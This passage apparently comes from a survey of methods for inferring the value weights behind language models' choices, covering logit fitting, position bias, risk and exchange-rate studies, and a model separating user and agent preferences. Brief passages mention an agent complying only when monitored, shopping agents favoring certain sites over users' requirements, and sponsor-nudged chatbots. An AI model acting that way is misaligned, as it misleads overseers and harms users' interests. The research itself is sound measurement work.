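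Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior, has a matching result for agents that always act optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that the classical method yields only a set of inequalities that the costs must satisfy, even when the analyst knows the discount factor and the probability of moving from each situation to the next. Costs of zero everywhere always satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that observing optimal behavior under every possible pattern of consequences would remove this ambiguity, apart from the choice of zero point and unit. An analyst could approximate this by telling the assistant what criticism will lead to and varying the stated consequences, as long as that information doesn't also change the assistant's weights.

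## Measuring the weights a language model acts on

A language model's beliefs are less of a problem if the question states everything relevant. Most researchers who fit weights to a language model's choices therefore write the attributes into the prompt, such as a price, a risk or a number of lives. They fix the wording and the options, and tell the model to reply with a single letter. They ask each question in a fresh conversation, with the options in both orders, and either sample many answers or read the model's internal scores for the letters "A" and "B". After fitting a choice model, they change details that shouldn't matter and check whether the weights change too.

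### Reading utilities from a model's scores

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The softmax rule then turns the scores u into probabilities, with a setting T called the temperature:

P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster pointed out that this rule is algebraically the same as McFadden's logit model. Adding T times a Gumbel draw to each score and picking the token with the highest total gives exactly these probabilities. The score corresponds to systematic utility, and the temperature to the spread of the random part.

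Suppose a model has to choose between reply A and reply B, and its score for the letter "A" is 0.3 higher than its score for "B". At a temperature of 1, it picks A 57.4% of the time, like Ruth. It picks A 64.6% of the time at 0.5, 95.3% at 0.1, and always at zero. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, the analyst can read the gap of 0.3 directly. Estimating the gap to within ±0.1 from sampled answers would take about 1,570 answers.

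This equivalence doesn't show that a model has preferences. Any set of positive probabilities fits the formula, because the analyst can set each score to T × ln P. Even a program that picked the first reply 80% of the time, regardless of its content, would have "utilities" by this formula. The scores are utilities in a useful sense only if a single set fits the answers to many different questions.

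For example, a model might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. Each 70% rate implies a utility gap of 0.85. If each reply had one fixed utility, the three gaps would sum to zero, but here they sum to 2.5.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives has the same limitation. It holds automatically within one prompt, because the odds between two tokens depend only on their own scores. But adding a third reply to the prompt changes the model's input, which can change every score.

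### Twelve models choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five commercial ones, none of which reasoned before answering. The models dated from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1) to early 2026 (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4). Each model chose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a common measure of risk, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the open-weight models and mostly relied on repeated sampling for the commercial ones.

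They first ran six tests of whether the choices fit a stable utility:

- Completeness: the model answers with one of the allowed letters.
- Reflexivity: it is equally likely to pick either of two identical portfolios.
- Monotonicity: it favors a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.
- Transitivity: if it favors A over B and B over C, it favors A over C.
- Continuity: as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference to better, the odds pass through an even split.
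- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: a third portfolio that is worse than both others doesn't change the odds between them.

Every model scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.90 except for Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. The table gives the remaining tests along with the estimates from the fitted utility

V = return − β × (return² + standard deviation²)

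Here β is risk aversion, and the scale κ is the number of score points per unit of V. Because V is linear in β, the model avoids the reversal that Apesteguia and Ballester found in other models of risk.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives | Scale κ | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
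| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
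| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

All twelve models were risk averse, to different degrees. Starting from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation, Qwen 3 8B required about 0.2 percentage points of extra return to accept one more point of standard deviation, and Ministral required about 0.9.

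These differences partly reflect the wording of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same choices in a compact, table-like format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. A third wording, which mostly swapped in synonyms, gave Llama a β of 0.0058. Under each wording, a different model was the most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models. Gemma 4's estimates varied much less, from 0.0044 to 0.0050, so an analyst could reasonably report a single β for Gemma 4 but not for Llama 3.1 8B.

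The low scores on irrelevant alternatives are harder to interpret, because the index depends on κ. If the extra portfolio shifts the log odds by D, the index is 2/(1 + exp(D)). Gemma 4's 0.122 corresponds to a shift of about 2.7, enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%. Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 corresponds to a shift of only 0.16, but Llama's scores hardly respond to anything. Dividing each shift by κ accounts for this by expressing the shift in points of return, which gives roughly 4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma. By this measure, the extra portfolio disturbed Llama more than Gemma, even though Llama had the best index and Gemma the worst.

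Reflexivity depends on scale in the same way. Buchanan and Foster notice that models with a strong position bias also tend to violate independence and suggest that the two failures are related. Some of that association could arise because a high κ lowers both indices.

### Swapping the order of the options

Most of the models nearly always picked the same position when the two portfolios were identical. An appendix shows that position also determined some choices between different portfolios, although the main text treats the bias as harmless because it doesn't matter which of two identical portfolios a model picks. Across the seven open-weight models, position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both attributes. It did so in 14% of the comparisons that traded return against risk and 42% of those designed to be about equally good, which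 carry most of the information about weights.

The remedy is to ask in both orders and average the log odds rather than the percentages. Suppose reply A has a true advantage of 0.3 in log odds, being listed first adds 4, and being listed second subtracts 4. A's log odds are then 4.3 when it comes first and −3.7 when it comes second, which average to the correct 0.3. The corresponding win rates are 98.7% and 2.4%. These average to 50.5%, or log odds of only 0.02, so averaging percentages almost erases the preference.

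An analyst who sampled ten answers per order would probably see ten A's and then ten B's, and conclude that the model was indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a case like this. A Claude Opus model's answers to eight questions of taste, such as which café name is better, split almost evenly. The paper notes that the model could have been indifferent or could have been choosing the same position each time.

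As another check, the same work put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages. Translation moved the choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. The ordering of the Opus and Haiku models by how strongly they took sides stayed the same, so a comparison between models may be more reliable than either model's own numbers.

### Training a model towards a known weight

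Fine-tuning is one way to check the method, because the analyst knows the target weight. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the gap between its scores for two portfolios match κ times the utility gap, once with a nearly risk-neutral β of 0.0001 and once with a β of 0.0045. On portfolio pairs held out of training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

The paper reports that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but given its standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017), the targets are about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors from the estimates, so they fall well outside. These gaps are too small to matter for most purposes. A developer can evidently change how a model trades return against risk, at least for questions in this format.

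Matching the target doesn't make the rest of the model's behavior consistent. An earlier training run also produced a β of about 0.0001, but its score on irrelevant alternatives was only 0.36. The final version scored 0.95 because the researchers had added penalties for changing the odds when a bad third option appeared and for treating identical portfolios differently. With the same penalties and the higher β, the score was 0.80, below the untrained model's 0.92.

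### Models that reason first and models that never waver

All of these scores describe a model that answers immediately. If it writes out its reasoning first, the score for the final letter depends on what it has just written. Suppose the reasoning favors A 57.4% of the time. The gap might be +10 after the model concludes "so the honest reply is better" and −10 after it concludes the opposite. An analyst who measured the scores after only one round of reasoning would find an overwhelming preference, even though the model is close to evenly split.

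The probability that matters is an average over everything the model might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(A | reasoning)

This is a mixture of logits, like the mixed logit for a population, and generally isn't a logit itself. The temperature also affects which reasoning the model produces, so it no longer acts only as a scale. The analyst has to sample the whole response many times and count the final answers.

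Reasoning didn't make choices more consistent in the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested. The size of the position bias rose in all four, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the bias changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. Risk aversion fell in two models and rose in the other two.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models' direct answers with explained ones in an experiment about affordable housing. When the models explained before answering, their answers matched their direct ones 79.4% of the time for Qwen 2.5 14B, 70.3% for Phi-4 and 64.7% for Gemma 3 12B. All of Gemma's changes were toward less support, so they weren't just noise. When the models explained after answering, the match rose to 96.4% for Qwen and 98.6% for Gemma, but only to 79.4% for Phi-4. Much of Phi-4's instability therefore seems to come from any change in the format.

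All these reasoning results come from small models, which may reason poorly. But they show that weights measured from a model's instant answers can't be used in place of its weights when it deliberates.

Other models pose the opposite problem because their answers hardly vary. If a model picks A 98% of the time, there is a two in three chance that 20 sampled answers will all be A, which shows the direction of the preference but little about its strength. With open-weight models, the analyst can solve this by reading the scores. With a commercial model that doesn't reason, the analyst can double the temperature, which halves the log odds and lowers 98% to 87.5%, a rate that is easier to measure. Otherwise the analyst has to find pairs of options between which the model is closer to indifferent.

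At a temperature of zero, a language model's answers have no sampling noise, but a logit model may still fit its choices. The logit model's random term then represents whatever the weighted sum misses from one question to the next. The estimated scale describes how well the weighted sum fits choices across questions, and doesn't measure how often the language model would change its answer to the same question.

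### What a model would pay for a hotel room

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied this setting in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They combined the attributes from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel into 240 pairs of rooms, priced from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. In the prompt, they told the model that it was an assistant making decisions for a user and had to pick one room. They then used the fitted weights to calculate each model's willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars.

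The table shows two estimates per model, one for each order of the rooms, beside the values for the human guests.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
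| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All three models paid less than the guests for a view and more for club access and free cancellation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest (February 2026), was closest to the guests on most attributes and changed least when the order changed. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only to give a sense of scale, and there is no reason a model should match people who stayed at one hotel a decade ago.

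Dividing the fitted advantage of the first room by the weight on price also gives a money value for being listed first. For Llama, this was between about HK$660 and HK$960, more than a harbor view was worth to it. For Gemini, it was between about HK$100 and HK$150, while GPT-4o leaned slightly towards the second room.

The values depended heavily on how the prompt described an attribute. When the prompt no longer explained that the club included breakfast and evening cocktails, willingness to pay for club access fell by about half in every model. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. Reusens and colleagues fairly warn that hotels could exploit this. But the longer descriptions also mention more benefits, and a person might reasonably pay more for a club that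 serves breakfast. A cleaner test would lengthen the descriptions without adding benefits.

Information about the user moved the estimates even further. When the prompt described a business traveler whose company paid for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room, because the weight on price was close to zero. When the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room. Price alone predicted every choice, so the researchers could not report an estimate.

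They also tried four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a Claude Haiku model, but left them out of the results. The smaller models often picked the first room regardless of its features, or appeared to prefer higher prices. The published values therefore come from the models for which the method worked.

### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known attempt to measure a language model's values used the same kind of forced choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models, the newest from 2024, compare 500 possible events, such as receiving $5,000 or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a Thurstonian model, a form of probit in which each event has its own average utility and variance.

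This gives each event a free utility instead of building it from attributes, so the fit tests whether one ranking explains the choices. One ranking largely explained GPT-4o's choices. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's preferences on pairs they had held back, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Preference cycles became rarer in more capable models. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

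More controversial were the exchange rates. The researchers asked about saving different numbers of people from different countries, and then fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

N is the number of people saved. The exchange rate is the number of people from one country whose rescue has the same utility as rescuing one person from another. From these curves, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They also concluded that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

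Such numbers can be so large because the formula makes the exchange rate exponential. If two countries have the same a, the rate is exp((difference in b)/a). With a difference of 0.5, the rate is 1.6 when a is 1, 7.4 when a is 0.25, and about 22,000 when a is 0.05. A large exchange rate may mean that the model strongly favors one group, or that it hardly responds to the number of people saved. One rate in the preprint's chart of individual people was 6.4 × 10²¹, which can only be an extrapolation of the fitted curves. If a differs between countries, the rate also depends on the number of lives at which the analyst calculates it.

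Critics also objected to the wording. The model is asked which of two "observations about the state of the world" it would prefer, for example that some number of Americans or some number of Japanese people are saved, but isn't told that the other group will die. A model could therefore take the question to be about which news is better to hear, and its answer would then depend on what it believes about each country as well as on how it values lives. When one critic reran the released code on GPT-4o with the consequences for both groups spelled out in each option, the rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The lead author replied that the questions were deliberately about news, and that letting the models reason first brought the rates much closer to 1.

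The NeurIPS version describes tests with seven languages, altered punctuation, different phrasings and different option labels. The utilities from these tests correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. But exchange rates can change a lot even when the correlation across all events is high. If a is 0.25, a shift of 0.32 in the utility gap between two countries moves the rate from 6.2 to 1.7. The utilities run from about −3 to 3, so a shift of that size would barely affect the correlation. The evidence for a stable ranking of very different events is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular exchange rate.

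A forced choice also doesn't let a model answer that two groups are equal. Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but between $3,000 and the car it picked "A" whichever option came first. Averaging the two orders also made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices. This fits the finding that position mainly affects close decisions. But averaging would improve the fit even if position were a bias on top of a weak preference, and averaging percentages hides such a preference, as in the example with log odds of 4.3 and −3.7.

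*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, later repeated the measurement on newer models with a similar method. Only one of the models tested, Grok 4 Fast from 2025, valued lives about equally across race and sex. Similar results from several models make it less likely that the original finding was peculiar to GPT-4o, but the objection to the wording still applies if the new prompts use the same wording.

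*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted new Thurstonian utilities, including utilities for saving lives grouped by religion, country and animal species, using a median of about 9,100 answers for each model and topic. It also checks whether saving more members of the same group gets a higher utility, because an exchange rate means little otherwise. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior, so a utility that predicts answers to hypothetical questions may be a poor guide to what a model does in a task.

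### Ranking values by how often they win

Other researchers rank a model's values. DailyDilemmas, a 2024 benchmark by Chiu, Jiang and Choi, presents everyday moral dilemmas with two possible actions and records which values each action supports. ConflictScope, from 2025, has a language model write scenarios in which two chosen values conflict. It then ranks the values by which ones the tested model's responses favor.

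A ranking of this kind depends on how much of each value the dilemmas put at stake. Suppose a model has Ruth's weights of 0.6 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness. If every dilemma sets one point of honesty against one point of kindness, honesty wins 57.4% of the time and comes first. With the same weights but three points of kindness in every dilemma, honesty wins 42.6% of the time and comes second. A model will therefore look kind on a benchmark full of white lies that spare someone real distress, and honest on one full of serious frauds that spare someone mild embarrassment.

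Rankings are still useful for comparing models on the same dilemmas, or one model before and after training. To get a trade-off ratio, the researchers would also have to score how much of each value is at stake in every dilemma and vary those amounts independently.

Tests based on the Moral Machine come closer to this, because they vary the number and type of people at risk. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave these dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, models from 2022 and 2023, and estimated the average effect of each attribute. The models broadly shared human preferences for sparing people over pets and for saving more lives, but their choices tended to be more uncompromising. This could be a difference in scale alone, with the same trade-offs between attributes.

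ConflictScope also compared multiple-choice answers with free responses to a simulated user. In the free responses, models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal ones such as the user's autonomy. To learn how an assistant will treat its users, a developer should therefore measure its weights in conversations as well as in multiple-choice questions.

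## Whose weights show when an AI chooses for a person

An AI agent that buys, books or writes for someone may act on that person's values, its own, or a mixture, and weights fitted to its choices for that person don't show which. Here, the agent's "own values" are only the weights that would fit its choices if it had no user to follow. Telling a language model that it was booking a hotel for a student or a business traveler changed its fitted weights far more than rewording the prompt did.

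Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes the Luce Alignment Model to separate the two. Each option x has a positive score u(x) for the user and v(x) for the agent. For each choice, the agent follows the user's logit rule with probability α and its own logit rule otherwise. Its chance of choosing x from a menu S is

P(x) = α × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/v(S)

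where u(S) and v(S) are the total scores of everything on the menu. Suleymanov calls the scores utilities, but they correspond to exp(V) in the logit formula, so a score of 4 against 1 is a utility gap of ln 4, or about 1.39.

### Alignment and compliance

In this model, alignment is how similar the agent's scores are to the user's, and compliance is α, the probability that the agent follows the user.

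Suppose a user lets an agent reply to friends who send short stories. The agent picks one of three drafts: frank, brief or warm. The user's scores for them are 4, 1 and 1, the agent's are 1, 1 and 4, and α is 0.5.

| Rule | Frank, when the only other draft is brief | Frank, from all three | Brief, from all three | Warm, from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's | 80% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
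| Agent's own | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Observed mixture | 65% | 41.7% | 16.7% | 41.7% |

An analyst can convert the scores into value weights if the drafts are rated for honesty and kindness. Suppose the frank draft is 3 points more honest and 1 point less kind than the brief one, and the warm draft is 1 point less honest and 3 points kinder. The user's weights on honesty (h) and kindness (k) then satisfy 3h − k = 1.39 and −h + 3k = 0, so h is 0.52, k is 0.17 and the trade-off ratio h/k is 3. The agent's own ratio is 1/3. Fitting one logit model to the agent's choices among the three drafts would give a ratio of 1, which matches neither the user's ratio nor the agent's.

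An agent chooses as the user would if it is perfectly aligned, even if it never defers, or if it is perfectly compliant, even if its own values are the reverse of the user's. The match is more fragile when it depends on compliance. If compliance falls from 1 to 0.9, the aligned agent's choices don't change, but an agent with scores of 1, 1 and 4 sends the warm draft 21.7% of the time instead of 16.7%.

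### When the user's choices are known

The odds of frank over brief are 1.86 (65 to 35) when those are the only two drafts and 2.5 when the warm draft is also available, so IIA fails. Most choices of the warm draft come from the agent's own rule, so the user's rule accounts for more of the remaining choices between frank and brief. Suleymanov proves that the agent's choices satisfy IIA only if α is 0 or 1, or if the two sets of scores are proportional.

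If the analyst has observed the user's choices as well, this failure reveals α. Pick a candidate value a and subtract a times the user's choice shares from the agent's. If a is right, the remainder comes entirely from the agent's own logit rule, so its odds must be the same in both menus:

(0.65 − 0.8a) / (0.35 − 0.2a) = (0.417 − 0.667a) / (0.167 − 0.167a)

At a = 0.25 the two sides are 1.5 and 2. They are equal only at a = 0.5, where both are 1. Dividing the remaining shares by 1 − α then gives the agent's own choice probabilities, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which correspond to its scores of 1, 1 and 4.

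Detecting this IIA failure with 80% probability takes about 1,140 choices from each menu. With 1,000 from each, the estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.08, even if the user's probabilities are known exactly. An analyst can query a language model that often, but few people would answer the same question a thousand times. Suleymanov suggests that laboratory studies could use a synthetic user, whose choice probabilities the researcher sets.

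A perfectly compliant agent reveals nothing about its own values, and a nearly compliant one reveals little. At α = 0.95, only one choice in 20 comes from the agent's own rule, so recovering that rule multiplies sampling error by 20. Even if α and the user's probabilities were already known, after 10,000 choices among the three drafts the 95% interval for how often the agent's own rule picks the frank draft would extend about 19 percentage points either way.

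### When only the agent's choices are known

Outside the laboratory, an analyst may see what an agent chose but not what its user would have chosen. Swapping the two sets of scores and replacing α with 1 − α leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the analyst can't tell from these data which scores belong to the user. Suleymanov shows that, apart from this swap, the two sets are generically identified when there are at least four options, meaning that the exceptions make up a negligible fraction of possible scores. The analyst can therefore still measure how far apart the two sets are.

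The method fixes both scores for some option x at 1. Suppose k is the user's score for another option y. In every menu, the user's rule picks y exactly k times as often as x, so in the quantity

k × (share of x) − (share of y)

the user's part cancels. What remains is (1 − α)(k − v(y))/v(S), and its reciprocal is proportional to v(S), the agent's total score for the menu. These totals add up in a simple way: the total for {x, y, z, t} plus the total for {x, y} equals the total for {x, y, z} plus the total for {x, y, t}. The four reciprocals must satisfy the same equation, which becomes a cubic equation in k. The agent's score for y is also a solution, by the same argument with the roles reversed.

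The third solution is usually spurious. In one of Suleymanov's examples, the solutions for the second option are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. The pair 2 and 0.8 implies that α is 0.75 or 0.25, and the pair 2 and 1.34 implies 0.41 or 0.59. The pair 0.8 and 1.34 would require a negative probability. Repeating the calculation for the other options leaves only 0.75 or 0.25. Requiring the same α for every option also shows which scores go together, except when α is exactly one half, because then either assignment fits.

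That exception is a weakness of this step in the method, and a 50–50 mixture can still be identified. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) cites a proof by Chierichetti and coauthors that choices from pairs and triples identify any 50–50 mixture of two logit models with as few as three options, up to the swap. Unequal mixtures of three options can fail to be identified even if α is known, but Tang proves that this happens only in a negligible set of cases. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that pairs alone are generically enough with five or more options, and triples alone with four or more.

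Counting unknowns helps explain these numbers. With four options there are seven unknowns: three free scores in each set, plus α. The six pairs give only six independent percentages, while the four triples give eight. With five options there are nine unknowns, and the ten pairs give ten percentages. Identification is impossible when there are fewer independent percentages than unknowns, but having enough of them doesn't guarantee it.

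The exceptions may be mathematically rare, but some are easy to imagine. If an agent follows the user's preferences half the time and reverses them the other half, with v(x) = 1/u(x), it chooses each option in any pair 50% of the time. Choices among three options can reveal this mixture, as they can with the two camps of labelers who had opposite honesty weights.

Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field, because an agent might defer to its user only when monitored. Because of the swap, however, a fall in α from 0.9 to 0.1 would look like no change unless the analyst could tell which set of scores was the user's, for instance from choices the user made in the laboratory.

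### Other explanations for the same choices

An order effect can produce the same percentages as the half-compliant agent. Suppose an agent has one set of values, under which the frank and warm drafts are equally good and the brief one is 0.62 worse in log odds. The brief draft is always listed second of three, and being in the middle lowers an option's log odds by another 0.30. When offered only the frank and brief drafts, this agent picks frank 65% of the time. When offered all three, it picks frank 41.7% of the time, brief 16.7% and warm 41.7%. An analyst using the Luce Alignment Model would conclude that the agent follows the user half the time and has a second set of values that strongly favors warmth. Rotating the order of the drafts would reveal the mistake.

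If neither the user's rule nor the agent's own would ever pick a decoy, adding it to two other options barely changes u(S) or v(S), so the model predicts that the odds between those two will stay the same. A second set of values therefore can't explain why a portfolio worse than both others changed the odds in Buchanan and Foster's tests. No mixture of logit rules can explain why adding one option would make another more popular.

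The model can also be tested, because every pair of menus that shows an IIA failure must imply the same α. With four options and data only on the agent's choices, there are 17 independent percentages and seven unknowns, so the data can contradict a wrong model in many ways. With three options there are five percentages and five unknowns, so the data provide little or no check.

An agent could also combine the two sets of values within each choice instead of alternating between them. Averaging the user's and the agent's utilities for the three drafts gives scores of 2, 1 and 2. The odds of frank over brief are 2 in every menu, so IIA holds. Because these choices differ from the user's, the model would assign the agent a compliance of zero, even though the user's values have half the weight in each score.

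The model can also mistake a difference in scale for misalignment. If the user's scores are 4, 1 and 1, an agent with scores of 16, 1 and 1 has the same trade-off ratio and twice the scale. The model treats this agent as misaligned because its scores are not proportional to the user's. Analysts should convert the recovered scores to value weights and compare trade-off ratios.

The best way to separate these possibilities is probably to change the user and keep the agent and the menus the same. If the agent alternates between two rules, one set of scores should change with the user and the other should not, which would also show which set reflects the user. If it averages them, its single set of scores should shift by only part of the difference between the users. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) hints at a component that doesn't change with the user. Agents built to represent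 different people gave much more similar answers than the people did, and they never chose "neither", although some of the people had. But the agents also fell back on general statements of their users' values when they lacked specific information, so missing information could account for some of the similarity.

### Evidence from agents that choose for people

Suleymanov's paper is purely theoretical, but several experiments bear on parts of its model. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) is the closest to its laboratory setting and includes both people's own choices and an agent's choices for them. 267 people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an agent, Claude Opus 4.5. They then made 13 similar choices, which the agent tried to match. It matched 65% with no information about the person, 71% with the written instructions and 74% with the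 person's earlier choices. A standard model of risk aversion with logit noise, fitted to the same earlier choices, matched 75%.

Most of the difference between instructions and choices came from how people described themselves. When Claude wrote the instructions from the person's earlier choices, the match rose to 73%. Under the Luce Alignment Model, any such mismatch would be attributed to the agent's own values, although it could also arise because a user wrote "go for the highest prize" without quite meaning it. An IIA test can't separate these two explanations in Ellis and Huang's data because every menu had only two lotteries.

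Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, come close to observing an agent's own choice rule. They told three AI models from 2025 to shop for someone who had given no particular requirements. In a mock online store with eight products per page, they randomized positions, badges, prices and ratings, and fitted a logit model to the choices. The store's "Overall Pick" badge offset a price increase of 92% for Claude Sonnet 4, 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A place in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price for the first two models but only a 17% increase for Gemini.

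When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the agents gave more weight to price and much less to the badge, but position still affected their choices. A user's stated priorities can therefore change an agent's weights without removing the effect of position, which serves nobody's values.

These agents responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do in other studies. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which included a human comparison group, found much larger differences between agents and people. Price moved people's choices by 9.4 percentage points and ratings moved them by 5, while some agents' choices moved by more than 90. Price effects became stronger when ratings were equal, which suggests that some agents put ratings first. A difference in scale alone wouldn't produce that pattern.

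Later work found that agents favor particular websites. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 agents search for products, hotels and academic papers, and rotated the results so that each item appeared in every position. They compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. Agents selected the worse item in a median of 68% of these cases when it came from a site they favored and the better item came from a site they avoided, and in 2% when the sites were reversed. Relabeling an item as coming from a favored site also made agents select it more often.

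The requests didn't ask for those sites, so the weight seems to have come from the agent. But Song and colleagues did not observe what the users would have chosen, and many people also trust some booking sites more than others. The preference shrank when information missing from the listings was supplied, so part of it probably reflected beliefs about that information.

Other agents' choices fit a single set of scores quite well. El Housni and Ibn Brahim (2026), in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets*, collected 32,400 product rankings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models acting for budget-sensitive, value-seeking and premium-seeking shoppers. They fitted a separate model for each provider, type of shopper and product category, applying the logit formula to the first choice, then to the second choice from the remaining products, and so on. On menus not used in the fitting, the highest-scoring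 product was the AI's top choice out of ten 78.8% of the time, and the fit was no worse than on the original menus. If the choices had strongly mixed two very different rules, the fit on new menus would probably have been worse. But even choices that satisfied IIA exactly would be consistent with full alignment, full compliance or no compliance at all.

A third party's interests can also affect the choice. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) studied chatbots whose operators nudged them towards sponsored products. The most effective short request a user could add cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. An analyst who fitted only two sets of scores, one for the user and one for the agent, would have to attribute the sponsor's influence to one of them.

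A sponsor's influence may not show up in the final choice rule. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asked one question and passed the answer to a recommender that didn't know which product was sponsored. When the assistant was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's commercial interest but asked the assistant to stay helpful, didn't change the share.

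In one example, two simulated users with opposite priorities both said that comfort mattered more to them than battery life, and the assistant recommended the same headphones to both. These were the better choice for the user who cared most about comfort, but the other user cared most about a feature the assistant never mentioned and would have been better off with the rival product. The assistant followed what it knew of each user's preferences, so it would pass a test of whether it follows stated preferences.
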